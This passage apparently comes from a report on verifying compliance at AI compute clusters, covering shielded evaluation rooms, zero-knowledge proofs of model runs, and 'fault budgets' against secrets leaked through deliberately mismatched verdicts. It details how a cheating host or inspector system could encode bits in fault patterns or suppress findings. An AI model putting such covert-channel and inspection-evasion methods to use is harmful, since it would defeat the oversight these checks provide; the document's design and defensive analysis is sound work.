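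MIRI estimates that the materials would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would add to the cost, and dismantling ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. The survey took three weeks and nobody has built a prototype, so the survey is better evidence that the approach is worth testing than that it works. MIRI is also unsure whether even destructive inspection would find the best-hidden devices.

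The evaluation room needs much stronger protection, but it is much smaller. According to MIRI, some existing high-security enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. That is hard to achieve around a whole cluster, which needs large openings for air, power and fibre, but more realistic for three racks. The room serves no customers, so evaluations can run slowly and verdicts can be released at fixed times. The host would presumably want to control the filters and noise transmitters there, because its secrets are at risk. Installation and power supply remain open questions, as they do for the gateway, and so does how to feed in data securely.

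Zero-knowledge proofs would make the room unnecessary, because the host could prove that it ran the declared model without giving the inspectors' equipment access to its data. In one demonstration, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a cluster of 200,000 could still prove about 11,000 answers a day. If none of those proofs failed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce a chip's rounding, so Cankaya treats them as a backup until the technology improves.

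### Faults that carry messages

The inspectors' system in the room cannot send a secret out in a verdict, because the verdict would not match those of the other systems and nothing would leave. But it could leak a secret by deliberately giving a mismatched verdict whenever a particular bit of the secret was 1, since the inspectors outside would notice that no verdict had arrived. As at the gateway, Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit, and proposes a limit on the number of faults, or fault budget, beyond which the two sides investigate.

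A fault can reveal more than one bit if the inspectors can see which challenge failed. Suppose the room handles 3,000 challenges a month and the budget allows two faults. There are about 4.5 million ways to place up to two faults among them, so the pattern could encode 22 bits a month, enough to leak a 256-bit key in a year. If the room instead gave one verdict for every 300 challenges, there would be only 56 possible patterns a month, or just under six bits. However, one accidental fault would then hold up the verdict on all 300.

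The host can also exploit faults. If the inspectors' system and the third party's system both find a violation, the host can make its own system disagree, which keeps the finding from leaving the room. The inspectors learn only that something went wrong. The budget therefore has to cover the host's system as well, and an investigation has to follow up on which systems disagreed with each other.

The right budget depends on how often equipment fails when the host is honest. If it causes one unexplained failure in 10,000 challenges, or 0.3 a month, an honest host would exceed a budget of two a month about once in 23 years. But across 100 honest sites, the budget would be exceeded about four times a year, so exceeding it once cannot count as proof of cheating. A host that falsified one record in 1,000 would exceed the budget in about 64% of months and would have a 95% chance of doing so at least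 once in three months. Repeated failures are much stronger evidence of cheating than a single one.

Exact repetition makes the cause of a mismatch easier to find. If a memory error in the room caused the mismatch, it will probably disappear when the systems run the challenge again. If the host recorded the wrong batch size by mistake, it can supply the right one, and the result should then match to the last bit. A false record will keep failing. An accurate record will also keep failing if the host's chip made an error in the original computation, but such errors should be rare and should be no more common in work that the host has reason to hide.

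A patient cheat could still build a copy of the room and practise until its faults looked natural. Cankaya wants a procedure in which the host discloses more at each stage until the two sides can tell whether the fault came from error or malice, but leaves the details to negotiators. The two sides could begin by repeating the challenge, then swap in a randomly chosen spare for the system whose result did not match. Like the gateway's hash processor, the suspect machine could not leave the site, so specialists from both sides would have to examine it in the room. If that did not settle the matter, someone both sides trusted might have to read the disputed records, and they would need to have agreed on that person beforehand.
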